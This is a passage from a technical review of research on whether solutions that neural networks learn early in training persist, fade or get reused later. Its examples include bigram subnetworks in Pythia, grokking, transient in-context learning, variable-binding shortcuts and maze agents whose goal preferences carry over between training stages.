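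All of these results concern retained behaviour. Nakkiran and colleagues note that a network in the linear phase may have a very complex decision boundary that only happens to agree with a linear classifier on most of the data. So even the early network need not contain a linear classifier that could survive as a component.

They also analyse a case simple enough to show which weights hold the early solution. Each example has a signal, which matches its label with probability 1 − p, and a tag, a single nonzero entry among a very large number of other inputs. A linear model can fit every training example, including those with a misleading signal, by putting weight on the tags. They prove that if SGD starts from the rule that uses only the signal, it will fit all the training examples and still classify a fraction 1 − p of new ones correctly. New examples almost never share a tag with an old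 one, so the memorised corrections almost never affect them. This is the additive arrangement, in which later training adds a correction to the old rule without replacing it.

However, according to the formula, the final weights do not depend on the starting weights. The weight on the signal ends near 1 − 2p whether it starts at 1 or at 0. With p = 0.1, it ends near 0.8 in both cases. The simple part survives because training on the data keeps its weight near this value, and a model that started without it would have learned it anyway.

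An even simpler solution, the best answer that ignores the input, behaves in the same way. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, found that networks learn this answer first, which under squared error is the average label. For deep linear networks with a bias (a constant extra input), they derived the exact course of training. The network's function is a sum of separate modes, and the strength of each mode rises along an S-shaped curve to a fixed value and stays there. The constant answer is the first mode to grow, and it remains in the sum after training, but its final strength depends only on the data.

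### Stages of word prediction

Language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), also learn simple predictors first. A unigram predictor uses only how common each token is, a bigram predictor uses the current token, and in general an n-gram predictor uses the last n − 1 tokens. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites a study of five training runs of a model with 117 million weights. The model's predictions came to resemble unigram predictions first, then bigram predictions, and so on up to at least n = 5.

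There is a reason to expect the bigram predictor to stay useful after the model has moved on. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) uses an exact identity to choose what its probes should look for:

log p(next | last two tokens) = log p(next | last token) + correction.

The correction measures how much the earlier token changes the probability of the next token. Suppose "York" follows "New" 30% of the time, but 60% of the time when the word before "New" is "in". The correction is then log 2. A model that already has a bigram predictor can become a trigram predictor by learning only these corrections, so its easiest next step keeps the bigram predictor in use. But a network could also learn the probabilities for longer sequences directly.

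Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for such stages in the LLC. They trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights, estimated the LLC of the whole network at many checkpoints, and placed a stage boundary wherever the curve briefly flattened. They then checked what else had changed in each stage:

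- **Steps 0 to 900.** The model learned bigram statistics. By the end, its cross-entropy against the true bigram frequencies was only 0.3 nats above the lowest possible value (a nat is about 1.44 bits).
- **Steps 900 to 6,500.** It learned common sequences of three and four tokens and began to depend on information about each token's position.
- **Steps 6,500 to 8,500.** Two attention heads in the first layer came to attend to the previous token. The LLC fell.
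- **Steps 8,500 to 17,000.** Two heads in the second layer became induction heads, and the model got better at using earlier text to predict what came next.

A fifth stage showed no significant change in anything they measured. Other training runs divided in similar ways.

The curve suggests when the network reorganised, but not what happened to the bigram predictor. The LLC could rise because the model kept its bigram part and added corrections, or because it rebuilt everything as one computation. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the fall in the third stage may come from interaction between heads, so it does not establish that the model dropped an early part. They leave open for future work whether changes in the LLC cause changes in structure. The refined LLC was a later attempt to look more closely, and in a similar small model it helped to show that first-layer heads that handled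 simple word sequences early in training later stopped doing so.

An early predictor may also show up in the mistakes that a later model still makes. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained OPT, a language model design from Meta, on 100 million words. At each checkpoint they tested whether it assigned higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones. In 24 of the 67 types of grammar test, it favoured the ungrammatical sentences both early and late in training. It went from wrong to right in nine types and from right to wrong in none.

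For some of these failures, they propose that the model is following word pairs. In one type of test, the ungrammatical sentences contain common pairs such as "What is", while the grammatical ones have "What" followed by a noun. For other types, they suggest the cause is the particular verbs used or the odd meanings of some sentences. A surviving bigram predictor would produce stubborn errors like these. But their model was less accurate overall than a plain 5-gram model from earlier work. It may not have trained for long enough to learn anything better, in which case the errors would not show an early solution persisting alongside a later one.

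### A bigram predictor inside larger models

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, tested directly whether a trained language model contains a small set of weights that predicts like a bigram model when every other weight is set to zero.

To find one, they froze the model and gave each weight a multiplier between 0 and 1. They then trained only the multipliers, which together form a mask, to minimise

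cross-entropy(bigram predictions, masked model's predictions) + α × (average multiplier).

The cross-entropy pushes the masked model to predict the next token from the current one alone. The penalty, scaled by α, pushes the multipliers towards zero. During training, the procedure forces each multiplier towards 0 or 1, so the result is in effect a list of weights to keep.

In Pythia-1B, about 1.4 million of the 805 million weights under the mask, or 0.17%, were enough to closely match a bigram model. Chang and Bergen compared surprisal, which is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to the actual next token. The subnetwork's surprisal correlated at 0.959 with that of a true bigram model, compared with 0.632 for the full model. Across models of different sizes, the match stopped improving once the subnetwork had roughly 10 million weights, so a bigram predictor takes up a smaller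 share of a larger model.

Most of the subnetwork's weights are in the feed-forward part of the layers, which processes each token separately, and the largest group is in the first layer. In the full model, that layer abruptly turns the representation of the current token towards a prediction of the next one, and the subnetwork reproduces this change. Removing the subnetwork greatly increased the loss, about as much as removing a slightly larger set of weights chosen to imitate the full model as well as possible, and the damaged model repeated one common token. Removing a random set of the same size from the same places had almost no effect.

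Chang and Bergen tested whether the subnetwork persists through training, using 16 checkpoints of Pythia-1B and similar series for two smaller models. They found bigram subnetworks long after the full models had stopped predicting like bigram models. In Pythia-1B, the subnetworks performed best around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's own predictions were most bigram-like. After that, the same number of weights did slightly worse. Chang and Bergen estimate that 500,000 weights could reach a correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000 and 0.919 at step 143,000, the end of training. They suggest this decline occurred because later training partly reused the bigram weights for more subtle predictions.

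These results come closer to showing an inherited subroutine than anything in the classifier study, but the evidence has several gaps. A new mask was trained at each checkpoint, so the results show that a good bigram subnetwork can still be found later in training, but not that it consists of the same weights. The masks also excluded the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and convert its output back into tokens. These vectors hold a good deal of bigram information, so 0.17% understates the predictor's size. That figure is also a count of weights, which is a different measure from the LLC.

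The search for a mask can also create a predictor that the network never learned. With no penalty on size, Chang and Bergen found a mask for a randomly initialised Pythia-1B whose correlation with bigram surprisal was 0.896. When they gave the random network trained embeddings, the correlation rose to 0.986, against 0.987 for the fully trained model. Without the penalty, a mask keeps about half of the weights, so this does not show that 0.17% of a random network would be enough. The ablations show that the weights in the small subnetwork matter to the trained model, but those weights may serve other functions when the rest of the network is running. Chang and Bergen do not claim that the full model makes a bigram prediction at some early layer and then revises it.

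### Would the bigram part be there anyway?

Even if the subnetwork is real and contributes to the full model's output, it may exist because it is useful rather than because it was learned early.

Chang and Bergen also trained masks to reproduce the full model's predictions instead of a bigram model's. When these masks were forced to keep very few weights, the masked models' predictions were closer to a bigram model's than to the full model's. In Pythia-1B, such a mask shared 15 times as many weights with the bigram subnetwork as expected by chance. Bigram prediction therefore seems to be a very good use of a small number of weights at the end of training as well as at the beginning. This could explain both why the model learns it first and why it is still there later, without the early learning having caused it to persist. The subnetwork's location does not help show whether it did, because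 the masks disproportionately kept first-layer weights even in untrained networks.

*Lost but not erased* (2026) compares speech models that differed only in their early training. Some learned German first and then switched to another language, while control models learned English first and then made the same switch. When both groups later trained on German, the models that had learned it before reached 70% accuracy sooner, but they lost this advantage when the experimenters removed the earliest layers. The control models had also learned an early language, so the advantage came from early exposure to German specifically, not from early learning in general. However, whatever remained from that exposure could have been dormant until it helped the models relearn German. The bigram studies do find a component in use, but they have no control group that skipped the bigram phase.

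Such a control would be hard to arrange, since bigram prediction helps on almost any text. One could penalise a model for bigram-like predictions early in training, then lift the penalty once it had learned to use longer contexts. If a bigram subnetwork of the usual size still appeared, early learning would not be necessary for it to form.

A component can also matter for nearly all of training and then matter much less. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) follows several circuits through the training of OLMo-2-1B, a language model trained on about 4 trillion tokens. One circuit consists of the 30% of components that matter most for completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the name "Mary". The model depended on this circuit by 9 billion tokens, about 0.2% of training, and the circuit's necessity scores stayed between 50% and 70% until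 the end of the main stage. The scores then fell to between 9% and 13% during a short final stage, which used about 51 billion tokens of selected text and a falling learning rate.

This does not show that the circuit disappeared, because other components may have become able to perform the same function, so that removing it no longer hurt performance. Removing such a large circuit also does a lot of damage unrelated to the task. On a colour-copying test, removing the circuit after the final stage cut accuracy from over 90% to about 30%, but removing random components of the same capacity cut it to between 38% and 63%. Removing a smaller circuit, with 10% of the components, did no more damage than the random removal.

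### A heuristic that stayed and one that went

The clearest case of an early solution surviving later training comes from a small model that reads artificial programs. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a network with 12 layers and 37.8 million weights on programs of 16 assignments followed by a query. Each assignment gives a variable either a digit (b = 8) or the value of an earlier variable (q = b). If a later line is z = q and the query is for z, the network has to trace z to q, then to b, to find 8. Chains have up to four steps, and the programs also contain distractor chains.

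The network learned in three phases. For the first 800 steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and was right about 12% of the time. Between steps 1,200 and 14,000, it was right about 56% of the time, using two shortcuts. One was to give the digit on line 1, and the other the digit on line 2 if there was one. These work because long chains tend to start near the top of the program. From about step 34,000, it could follow chains in general, and accuracy eventually passed 99.9%.

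To see which computation the network was using, Wu and colleagues changed the digit at the start of the chain, say from 8 to 3, and ran both versions of the program. They then copied the network's internal state at one layer and one token from the altered run into the original run. If the output changed from 8 to 3, the copied state contained the answer.

When the answer came from line 1, the digit usually went straight to the last token of the program after the first layer. From the shortcut phase to the end of training, copying the state there changed the output more than 80% of the time. When the answer came from a later line, the digit instead moved along the chain of assignments through layers 6 to 9, and heads in layer 11 delivered it to the output. This is causal evidence that the network kept the line-1 shortcut as a separate route while building a longer one for other programs.

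The line-2 shortcut was active only in the early phase, after which the general mechanism took over its cases. The network learned both shortcuts at about the same time, so age alone cannot explain why it kept only the line-1 shortcut. The difference in their accuracy may explain it. In the shortcut phase, accuracy was over 90% when the answer was on line 1, but only about 65% when it was on line 2. Line 1 always contains a digit, because there is no earlier variable for it to refer to, but line 2 often does not contain one. If examples the network already solves put little pressure on it to change, the line-1 shortcut would have been under much less pressure than the line-2 shortcut. This explanation fits the accuracy figures, but Wu and colleagues did not test it.

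Tests on programs unlike those in training confirm that the network still relies on the line-1 shortcut. When the answer was on line 2 or below, the network did well on programs of 2 to 25 lines. When it was on line 1, accuracy dropped sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. As chains grew beyond four steps, accuracy also fell faster for answers on line 1. The general mechanism ought to handle these cases, but keeping the shortcut has made the network worse at them. Perhaps the general mechanism never learned to handle line 1, because the shortcut had already removed the errors that would have trained it. Or it may work on line 1 too, but the shortcut overrides it. Disabling the shortcut on short programs would help distinguish these explanations, since accuracy should recover only if the general mechanism can take over.

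Wu and colleagues describe the general mechanism as overriding the shortcut when necessary, which would make this another case of an old solution with a correction added. Their interventions do not quite establish this. They changed the digit that the query depends on, so when the answer was on line 5, the digit on line 1 was the same in both runs. The experiment therefore could not show whether the line 1 digit still reached the last token but was outweighed, or whether the network had switched the shortcut off for that program. Changing only the digit on line 1 in programs whose answer is elsewhere would distinguish these two possibilities.

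The shortcut also looks simpler than the general mechanism, since it moves a digit once instead of passing it along a chain, but there is no LLC estimate for either. All six training runs, which started from different random weights, went through the same three phases of accuracy, so none skipped the shortcut phase. The network might have the shortcut because it learned it early, or because so many programs have their answer on line 1 that any network would end up with it. One could test this by first training a network on programs whose answers are equally likely to be on any line, then switching to the original programs once it can follow chains. The network would then have a general solution before the training data favoured the shortcut.

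## Early solutions that later training removes or converts

The network that learned to trace variables kept its line-1 shortcut but lost its line-2 shortcut, although it had learned both at about the same time. Early solutions also faded in several other experiments, and the researchers often found out why. Later training sometimes removes the whole computation and sometimes keeps parts of it for a new use.

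### Grokking and the cost of a redundant part

Grokking is a sudden improvement on unseen examples long after a network has fitted all its training examples. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside a small network when it groks. They trained a one-layer transformer (the attention-based design behind most language models) to add two numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. The training set held 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right but failed on the other pairs until around step 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

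The finished network represents each number as an angle. For a frequency w = 2πk/113, it represents a and b by the sines and cosines of wa and wb, combines these into the sine and cosine of w(a + b), and gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). The score is highest when c is correct. With one frequency, some wrong answers score nearly as high, but the network adds the scores from five frequencies, and only the correct answer scores high on all of them.

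Memorised answers don't follow these five waves, so Nanda and colleagues could measure the two solutions separately. They removed the waves from the network's output and computed the loss on the training pairs to see how well the network did by memorisation alone. They also kept only the waves, to see how well the general method did by itself. For the first 1,400 steps the network memorised. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400 the general method formed and the network came to depend less on memorisation, but the loss on the full output stayed flat for both training and unseen pairs. Between steps 9,400 and 14,000, a phase Nanda and colleagues call cleanup, the loss on unseen pairs suddenly fell and the sum of the squared weights dropped sharply. The network's answers to unseen pairs improved only as the remaining memorisation disappeared, well after the general method had formed.

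Little of the memorised solution was left by the end of training. Without the internal directions that carry the five frequencies, the loss was 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network gets by giving all 113 answers equal probability. Keeping only the five frequencies in the output cut the loss by 70%, so whatever remained outside the general method slightly hurt performance.

Weight decay drove the removal. The networks did not grok without it or some other form of regularisation (a pressure in training towards small or simple weights). With Nanda and colleagues' settings, a weight that did not help lower the loss would shrink to 1% of its size over the 4,600 steps of cleanup.

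But the memorised weights still gave correct answers on the training pairs, so why did the loss not support them? Suppose a network must output 1 on each of four training examples. Its memorising part has a separate pair of weights for each example, and its general part has one pair that serves all four. Each pair contributes the product of its two weights, as when a signal passes through two layers. If the memorising part contributes a on every example and the general part contributes 1 − a, the outputs are correct whatever a is. The cheapest way to get a product of a is to set both weights to √a, which gives a sum of squares of 2a. The memorising part needs four such pairs and the general part needs one, so the total is

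4 × 2a + 2(1 − a) = 2 + 6a.

The penalty falls from 8 when the memorising part produces all of the output to 2 when the general part does. Shifting output to the general part always lowers the penalty and never raises the loss, so weight decay removes the memorising part completely. All four examples push on the general part, so it can hold its size when each push is only a quarter as strong as the decay. Only one example pushes on a memorised pair, and a push of that strength is too weak to maintain it.

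Redundancy alone would not have this effect. With a single training example, each part needs one pair and the total is 2 for any a, so the penalty does not favour either part. The effect also depends on depth. If each pair were a single weight, the total would be 4a² + (1 − a)², which is lowest at a = 0.2, so the memorising part would still do a fifth of the work. The example assumes that training has already produced both parts, so it does not explain why memorisation comes first.

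*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the same cleanup in networks that learn the operations of mathematical groups, where the sum of squared weights peaked at the end of memorisation. *Omnigrok* (2022) predicts that the time a network takes to generalise is inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay. The prediction failed when weight decay was very weak, where networks generalised sooner than predicted, perhaps because training itself has a regularising effect. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) reports that memorisation persists when weight decay is too weak and that the network collapses when it is too strong.

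In grokking, however, the early solution needs larger weights than the one that replaces it. Its removal during cleanup shows that a network can lose what it learned first, but this is weak evidence that a network would lose a rule that needs only small weights, such as a colour rule. The penalty on large weights that favours removing the early solution in grokking would favour keeping a colour rule over a replacement that did the same job with larger weights.

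### Images that keep only the simple statistics

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) report a simple early solution that seems to fade. They trained classifiers on real images and tested them throughout training on artificial ones. Some artificial images matched a class, such as trucks, only in the values each pixel tends to take, while others also matched it in how pairs of pixels vary together. The images were otherwise as random as possible, and the artificial versions of CIFAR-10 photographs look nothing like their classes to a person.

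Early in training, the networks classified many of these images correctly, and on some datasets they were more accurate on the single-pixel versions than on real images. Accuracy peaked first on the single-pixel versions and then, at a higher level, on the versions that also matched pairs of pixels. It then fell, often below chance, but it hardly fell on handwritten digits, probably because the simple statistics are enough to produce recognisable digits.

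In another test, Belrose and colleagues edited photographs of one class to give them the simple statistics of another. After about 1,000 training steps, one type of network assigned over 40% of the edited images to the other class, but it assigned far fewer later. This decline is less informative, because an edited aeroplane still has the shape of an aeroplane, and a network that has learned shapes should classify it as one.

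These results appear to conflict with the finding of Nakkiran and colleagues that networks retain an early linear classifier. A linear classifier gives an image x the score w·x. If the images of a class have mean μ and covariance Σ, the score has mean w·μ and variance wᵀΣw. The artificial images that match the pairwise pixel statistics of real images have the same μ and Σ, so a linear classifier should do about as well on them as on real images. The finished networks do much worse, so they do not behave like linear classifiers on these images. But Nakkiran and colleagues measured agreement only on real images, where simple statistics and shapes usually indicate the same class, so a network could switch from using statistics to using shapes and change few of its answers. The retained behaviour may therefore be limited to images like those in training.

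The fall in accuracy also does not prove that the old computation is gone. On a plain green picture with no animal in it, the shape detector could outweigh a colour rule that is still intact, because training has not taught the detector to stay inactive on such pictures. Similarly, the constant part in the linear networks of Rubruck and colleagues remains after it stops showing in the network's answers.

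Belrose and colleagues also tested Pythia language models on text that matched real text only in the frequencies of single tokens or of token pairs (bigrams). The loss reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. They attribute the second fall to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its input without changing its weights. Late in training, the largest model's predictions improved over the course of each sequence, which fits this explanation better than a return of the early predictor. In smaller models the loss later rose again, and they speculate that larger models have more room to retain early features. However, the bigram subnetwork that Chang and Bergen found in Pythia-1B performed best around step 4,000, long after the loss on such text had first started to rise. Worse performance on bigram text therefore does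 not rule out that a bigram component is still present.

### In-context learning that fades

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a task that a network could solve either by in-context learning or by memory. Each sequence contained eight handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth character to label. Three of the eight belonged to the same class as the ninth, so the network could find a match and copy its label. But each class also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorize the labels. To measure in-context learning alone, they replaced the labels with 0 and 1, assigned at random in each sequence.

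Accuracy on this test rose to a peak and then declined, while the training loss kept falling. Earlier work with the same set-up had stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak, so it did not show the decline. The early solution could answer every training sequence. Singh and colleagues suggest that it was replaced because attention always puts a little weight on the characters that don't match, which leaves a small loss that memorising the labels can remove.

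At moderate strengths, a penalty on squared weights preserved in-context learning, the early solution here, for as long as the experiments ran, and memorised labels faded instead. Singh and colleagues conclude that in-context learning needs smaller weights than memorisation. This agrees with the two-part example, in which the penalty removes whichever part needs larger weights, regardless of which came first. Penalising only the attention layers did not stop the decline of in-context learning, but penalising layers more likely to store the labels slowed it. In-context learning also faded more slowly in wider networks, as expected if the two solutions compete for limited capacity.

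In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) identified which parts the later solution reuses. They trained a network with two layers of attention heads on shorter sequences, each containing two labelled characters and a query. During in-context learning, heads in the first layer add some information about each character to the label that follows it. Heads in the second layer then find the label whose character matches the query and copy it to the output.

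In the later strategy, the first-layer heads attend to the label itself instead. The second-layer heads attend to the label that the network has learned to associate with the query's class, and copy it as before. This strategy relies on memory, but it works only if the correct label appears in the sequence. Performance was barely above chance when the label was absent.

To confirm that the second layer stays the same, Singh and colleagues replaced the second layer of every checkpoint with that of the finished network. Except at the very start of training, each checkpoint behaved as it had before, even at the height of in-context learning. When they instead replaced the first layer of later checkpoints with that of an earlier one, the later checkpoints behaved like the earlier one. The early solution therefore disappeared because the first layer changed, while its second layer remained part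 of the new solution.

To test whether the second layer is inherited, Singh and colleagues trained another network on sequences that only the later strategy could solve, so it skipped the in-context phase. They then froze its second layer and trained the rest of a network around it on a task that required in-context learning. Second layers taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training worked, so a suitable layer can form without the early phase. Layers taken later did not work, although the second layer of the ordinary finished network did. This difference could be a trace of the early phase, but the two networks had also trained on different data.

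They also switched some of these networks to the ordinary data. In-context learning never appeared in networks that had already formed the later strategy. One could train such networks on the ordinary data for a long time and then test their second layers in the same way. If those layers still could not support in-context learning, training history would be the better explanation.

The finished network also depends on its first layer, even though a one-layer network can learn the later strategy. When the researchers stopped the first layer from influencing which labels the second layer attends to, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 57.5%, where chance is 50%. This dependence may be left over from the in-context phase, but the experiment does not establish that.

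Singh and colleagues reproduce the rise and fall in a small model with the loss

L = (E₁ + μ)E₂ + α‖a‖²‖d‖².

E₁ is the error of in-context learning, which uses the vectors a, b and c, and E₂ is the error of the later strategy, which uses d, b and c. The shared vectors b and c represent the second layer, while a and d represent the two uses of the first layer. The loss multiplies the two errors, so reducing either one lowers it. But if μ is above zero, perfect in-context learning still leaves a loss of μE₂, so learning d can reduce the loss further. The last term penalises having a and d together. In the simulation, a has 20 entries and d has 160, which makes d slower to learn. The vector a forms first and then returns to zero as d develops.

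If μ is zero, a stays, which suggested that in-context learning would persist if it had no lasting disadvantage in accuracy. Singh and colleagues tested this by making one of the labelled characters identical to the query image, which makes matching easier. In-context learning then persisted in the two-layer network and showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer one.

### A general rule that gives way to memorised tasks

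*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) also describes an early solution that is more general than the later one, and uses the LLC to measure complexity. Each training sequence contains 16 pairs (x, y), where y is t·x plus noise, and x and t are lists of eight numbers. Each sequence uses a single t, taken from a fixed set of M "tasks". The network has to predict each y from the pairs before it.

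Two methods can solve this. Ridge regression works for any t and estimates it as

(XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY,

where X and Y hold the pairs seen so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. The other method is to memorise the M tasks and average them, with more weight on those that fit the pairs better. This is more accurate on the training tasks but fails on new ones.

At the end of training, the networks behaved as if they had memorised the tasks when M was 128 or less, and like ridge regression when M was 362 or more. For M between 16 and 128, the loss on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose, so the networks had approached the general method before moving away from it.

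Carroll and colleagues explain this with the free energy formula. With few tasks, memorising is both simpler and more accurate than ridge regression, so the network memorises from the start. With more tasks, memorising is still more accurate but becomes more complex, so the formula favours ridge regression at first and memorising later. As the number of tasks, M, grows, the difference in accuracy shrinks and the switch comes later. In the earlier example, a difference in loss ten times smaller would delay the switch from about 1,457 examples to about 19,800.

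The LLC estimates partly support this account. Among networks that had memorised the tasks, the LLC rose with M and passed that of ridge regression near the values of M where the temporary phase began. But it levelled off above M = 32, which Carroll and colleagues did not expect. The formula also predicts that ridge regression should always be replaced eventually, but with many tasks it never was. Carroll and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including too little training or capacity, but reach no firm conclusion. They also note that this trade-off does not explain grokking, where complexity falls.

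Because these measurements cover the whole network, they don't show what happened to the parts that did ridge regression. Later training could have deleted them or, as in the handwritten-character network, reused some of them.

### Features that change when deeper layers learn

An early feature can also survive in an altered form. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, show how training deeper layers can improve the features of earlier ones. Their example is a network that has to learn

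x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)².

Ideally, the lower layer would learn the target's first two terms and the higher layer would use them to build the rest. But if only the lower layer is trained, it fits the whole target as closely as it can. Its closest fit could be (x₁² + 0.32x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴, which mixes x₃ into a feature that should contain only x₁. This improves the fit because the target contains 0.2x₁⁴x₃², which a degree-four polynomial can only approximate. Once the higher layer fits that term properly, the x₃ in the lower feature becomes an error, and training reduces it.

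Allen-Zhu and Li prove a general version for a class of networks whose units square their inputs and whose target functions get a much smaller contribution from each further layer. Up to a constant factor, the squared error in an early layer's features is at most

(α²_next + ε²)/α²_early,

where α_early and α_next are the contributions of the early layer and of the first layer not yet trained, and ε is the remaining prediction error. Ignoring ε, if successive layers contribute 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the bound for the first falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 once the second has learned.

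They saw something similar in AlexNet, an image classifier. They trained its first layer alone for 80 epochs (passes through the training data), until its features stopped improving, and then trained all the layers together. Pictures of the features show that the first layer then improved further. In other classifiers, training one layer at a time stopped raising test accuracy after about three layers, and training all the layers together gave better results.

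In the polynomial example, the early feature is also more complicated than the final one, because it was compensating for a layer that had not yet learned. A feature can therefore appear early in training and become simple only later. Finding a simple component in the finished network and a similar one at an early checkpoint is not enough to show that the network inherited the simple version.

### When removal happens

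Later training is most likely to remove an early solution when another part of the network can handle the same training examples. The variable-tracing network may have kept its line-1 shortcut because its general mechanism never learned to handle line 1. Removing the shortcut would then raise the loss, and training would tend to restore it.

Regularisation affects which of two redundant parts remains, but an early solution can disappear without it. In-context learning faded even with no penalty on the weights. The later strategy was slightly more accurate and needed the same first-layer heads for a different purpose. Such a conflict can remove even an early solution that handles every training example, whereas two solutions that use separate weights could coexist unless the weight-decay penalty on one of them was too large.

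Removal can also take a long time. A researcher who stopped the handwritten-character experiment at 500,000 steps would have concluded that in-context learning was permanent. The decline was even slower when there were more classes to memorise. Evidence that an early solution persists therefore applies only to the length of training that the experiment covered.

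## What survives when the training objective changes

In most of the experiments so far, the task stayed the same throughout training, so an early solution could survive because it kept giving right answers. That explanation is weaker when a second stage of training rewards something else. If part of what the network learned in the first stage remains, either it still helps with the new task or the new training has not removed it.

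### Maze agents that learned one goal and then another

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to walk through small mazes to an object of a particular colour and shape. An agent gained 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each step that did not reach it. Three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring) gave 12 possible goals, and one agent trained on each for 3 million steps. Eight copies of each agent then trained for another 3 million steps, one on each of the eight red or black goals, which produced 96 two-stage agents. The second goal was the same as the first for 8 of these agents, shared either its colour or its shape for 40, and shared neither for 48.

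To find out what the agents had come to prefer, Brown and Young put them in mazes with two objects and recorded which one they reached first, if either. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with a colour or shape that had never been a goal, and ran 100 episodes for each pair. They then gave each object a score V for each agent, so that the probability of choosing A over B was

1/(1 + e^−(V_A − V_B)).

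As with chess ratings, the difference between two scores gives the probability of each choice. A lead of 1 means a 73% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training doesn't force an agent to be this consistent. An agent that chose A over B and B over C 73% of the time each could still choose C over A, and no set of scores would fit. But scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties. This figure covers all 298 agents in the study, including 190 that also saw an unrewarded object, or distractor, during training.

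Averaging the scores of all objects with a given colour or shape shows how much an agent values that feature. Values learned in the first stage of training lasted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds more than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Brown and Young found the same pattern across the two-stage agents when they compared training histories that differed only in one feature of the first goal.

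When two successive goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, but its value for the new feature grew less than usual. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent valued red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. This fits the idea that examples a network already solves teach it little. An agent that already walks towards anything red will reach the red cross from the start of the second stage, so it has little left to learn about crosses. Rewards usually dropped when the goal changed and then quickly recovered, but for some pairs of goals that shared a feature, they did not drop at all.

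However, the second-stage mazes in these 96 training histories contained only the current goal, so an agent that would still have chased a blue diamond was never penalized for it. The experiment shows that a preference can persist after it stops being rewarded, but not that it can persist when training penalizes it.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's choices from its list of training goals alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network with a few variables and simulates how training would change them:

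1. Describe each object by a list φ of its features, with 1 for each feature it has and 0 for the rest. The agent has a short list w of latent variables, and the value it gives the object is v = φ·Sw. The matrix S controls how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how learning about one feature affects another.
2. Convert the goal's value into the probability that the agent reaches it, σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^−v).
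3. Simulate a stage of training by changing w to increase J = σ(v) + τh(σ(v)). The entropy h is highest when the probability is 50%, so the second term keeps the agent from becoming certain. The number τ sets its strength.
4. Start the next stage from the w that the last one produced.
5. Compare the predicted choices with the real ones, and adjust S, τ and the starting value of w to bring them closer. All the agents share these numbers.

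Without a distractor, the gradient in the third step is

∇J = (1 − τv) σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) Sᵀφ.

The update to w always points along Sᵀφ and is zero only when v, the value of the goal, equals 1/τ. Each stage therefore moves w in a straight line until v reaches 1/τ.

Suppose there are only two features, red and cross. Each latent variable is the value of one feature and starts at 0. With τ = 0.5, training stops when the goal is worth 2.

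| Training history | Value of red | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 1 |
| Red object, then red cross | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red object | 2 | 1 |
| Red object, then cross of another colour | 2 | 2 |

An agent trained only on a red cross splits the value of 2 between its colour and its shape. If the agent has already learned to value red at 2, it values the red cross at 2 from the start, so it learns nothing about crosses. In the reverse order, it learns about crosses first and keeps what it learned. In the last row, training on a cross that isn't red leaves the value of red unchanged.

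The same calculation works for the real case of a red diamond followed by a red cross. The first stage gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. The red cross therefore starts with a value of 1, and the second stage splits the missing 1 equally between red and cross. The final values are 1.5 for red, 1 for diamond and 0.5 for cross, so the simulation reproduces the persistence, strengthening and inhibition together.

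A distractor adds a term that lowers the value of its features in proportion to how likely the agent is to choose it. Under this method, an old preference should therefore fade if the old goal reappears in the second stage as an unrewarded object.

With ten latent variables and 57 fitted parameters, the method predicted the choices of 298 networks with 4.8 million weights each. Its average error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for giving every outcome equal probability. A version without memory, which used only the last stage of training, did clearly worse, at 0.204. When Brown and Young fitted the parameters on single-stage agents and used them to predict the choices of two-stage agents, the errors were 0.185 with memory and 0.264 without.

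But a version that ignored the order of the stages scored 0.153, almost as well as the full method. Order matters when two goals share a feature, but it explains little of the overall variation in preferences. Most of what these agents retained therefore depended on what they had trained on, not on what they had learned first. This makes the result weaker evidence for inheritance than the word "persist" suggests.

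The small number of latent variables also does not show that the network contains a small component. The variables summarise the agent's choices, and a very complicated computation could produce choices that have a simple summary. Brown and Young did not look for the weights that hold the first-stage values or measure their complexity. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each training history. Their study provides evidence that behaviour is retained, and it describes unusually well which behaviour lasts.

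### A thin wrapper over an old ability

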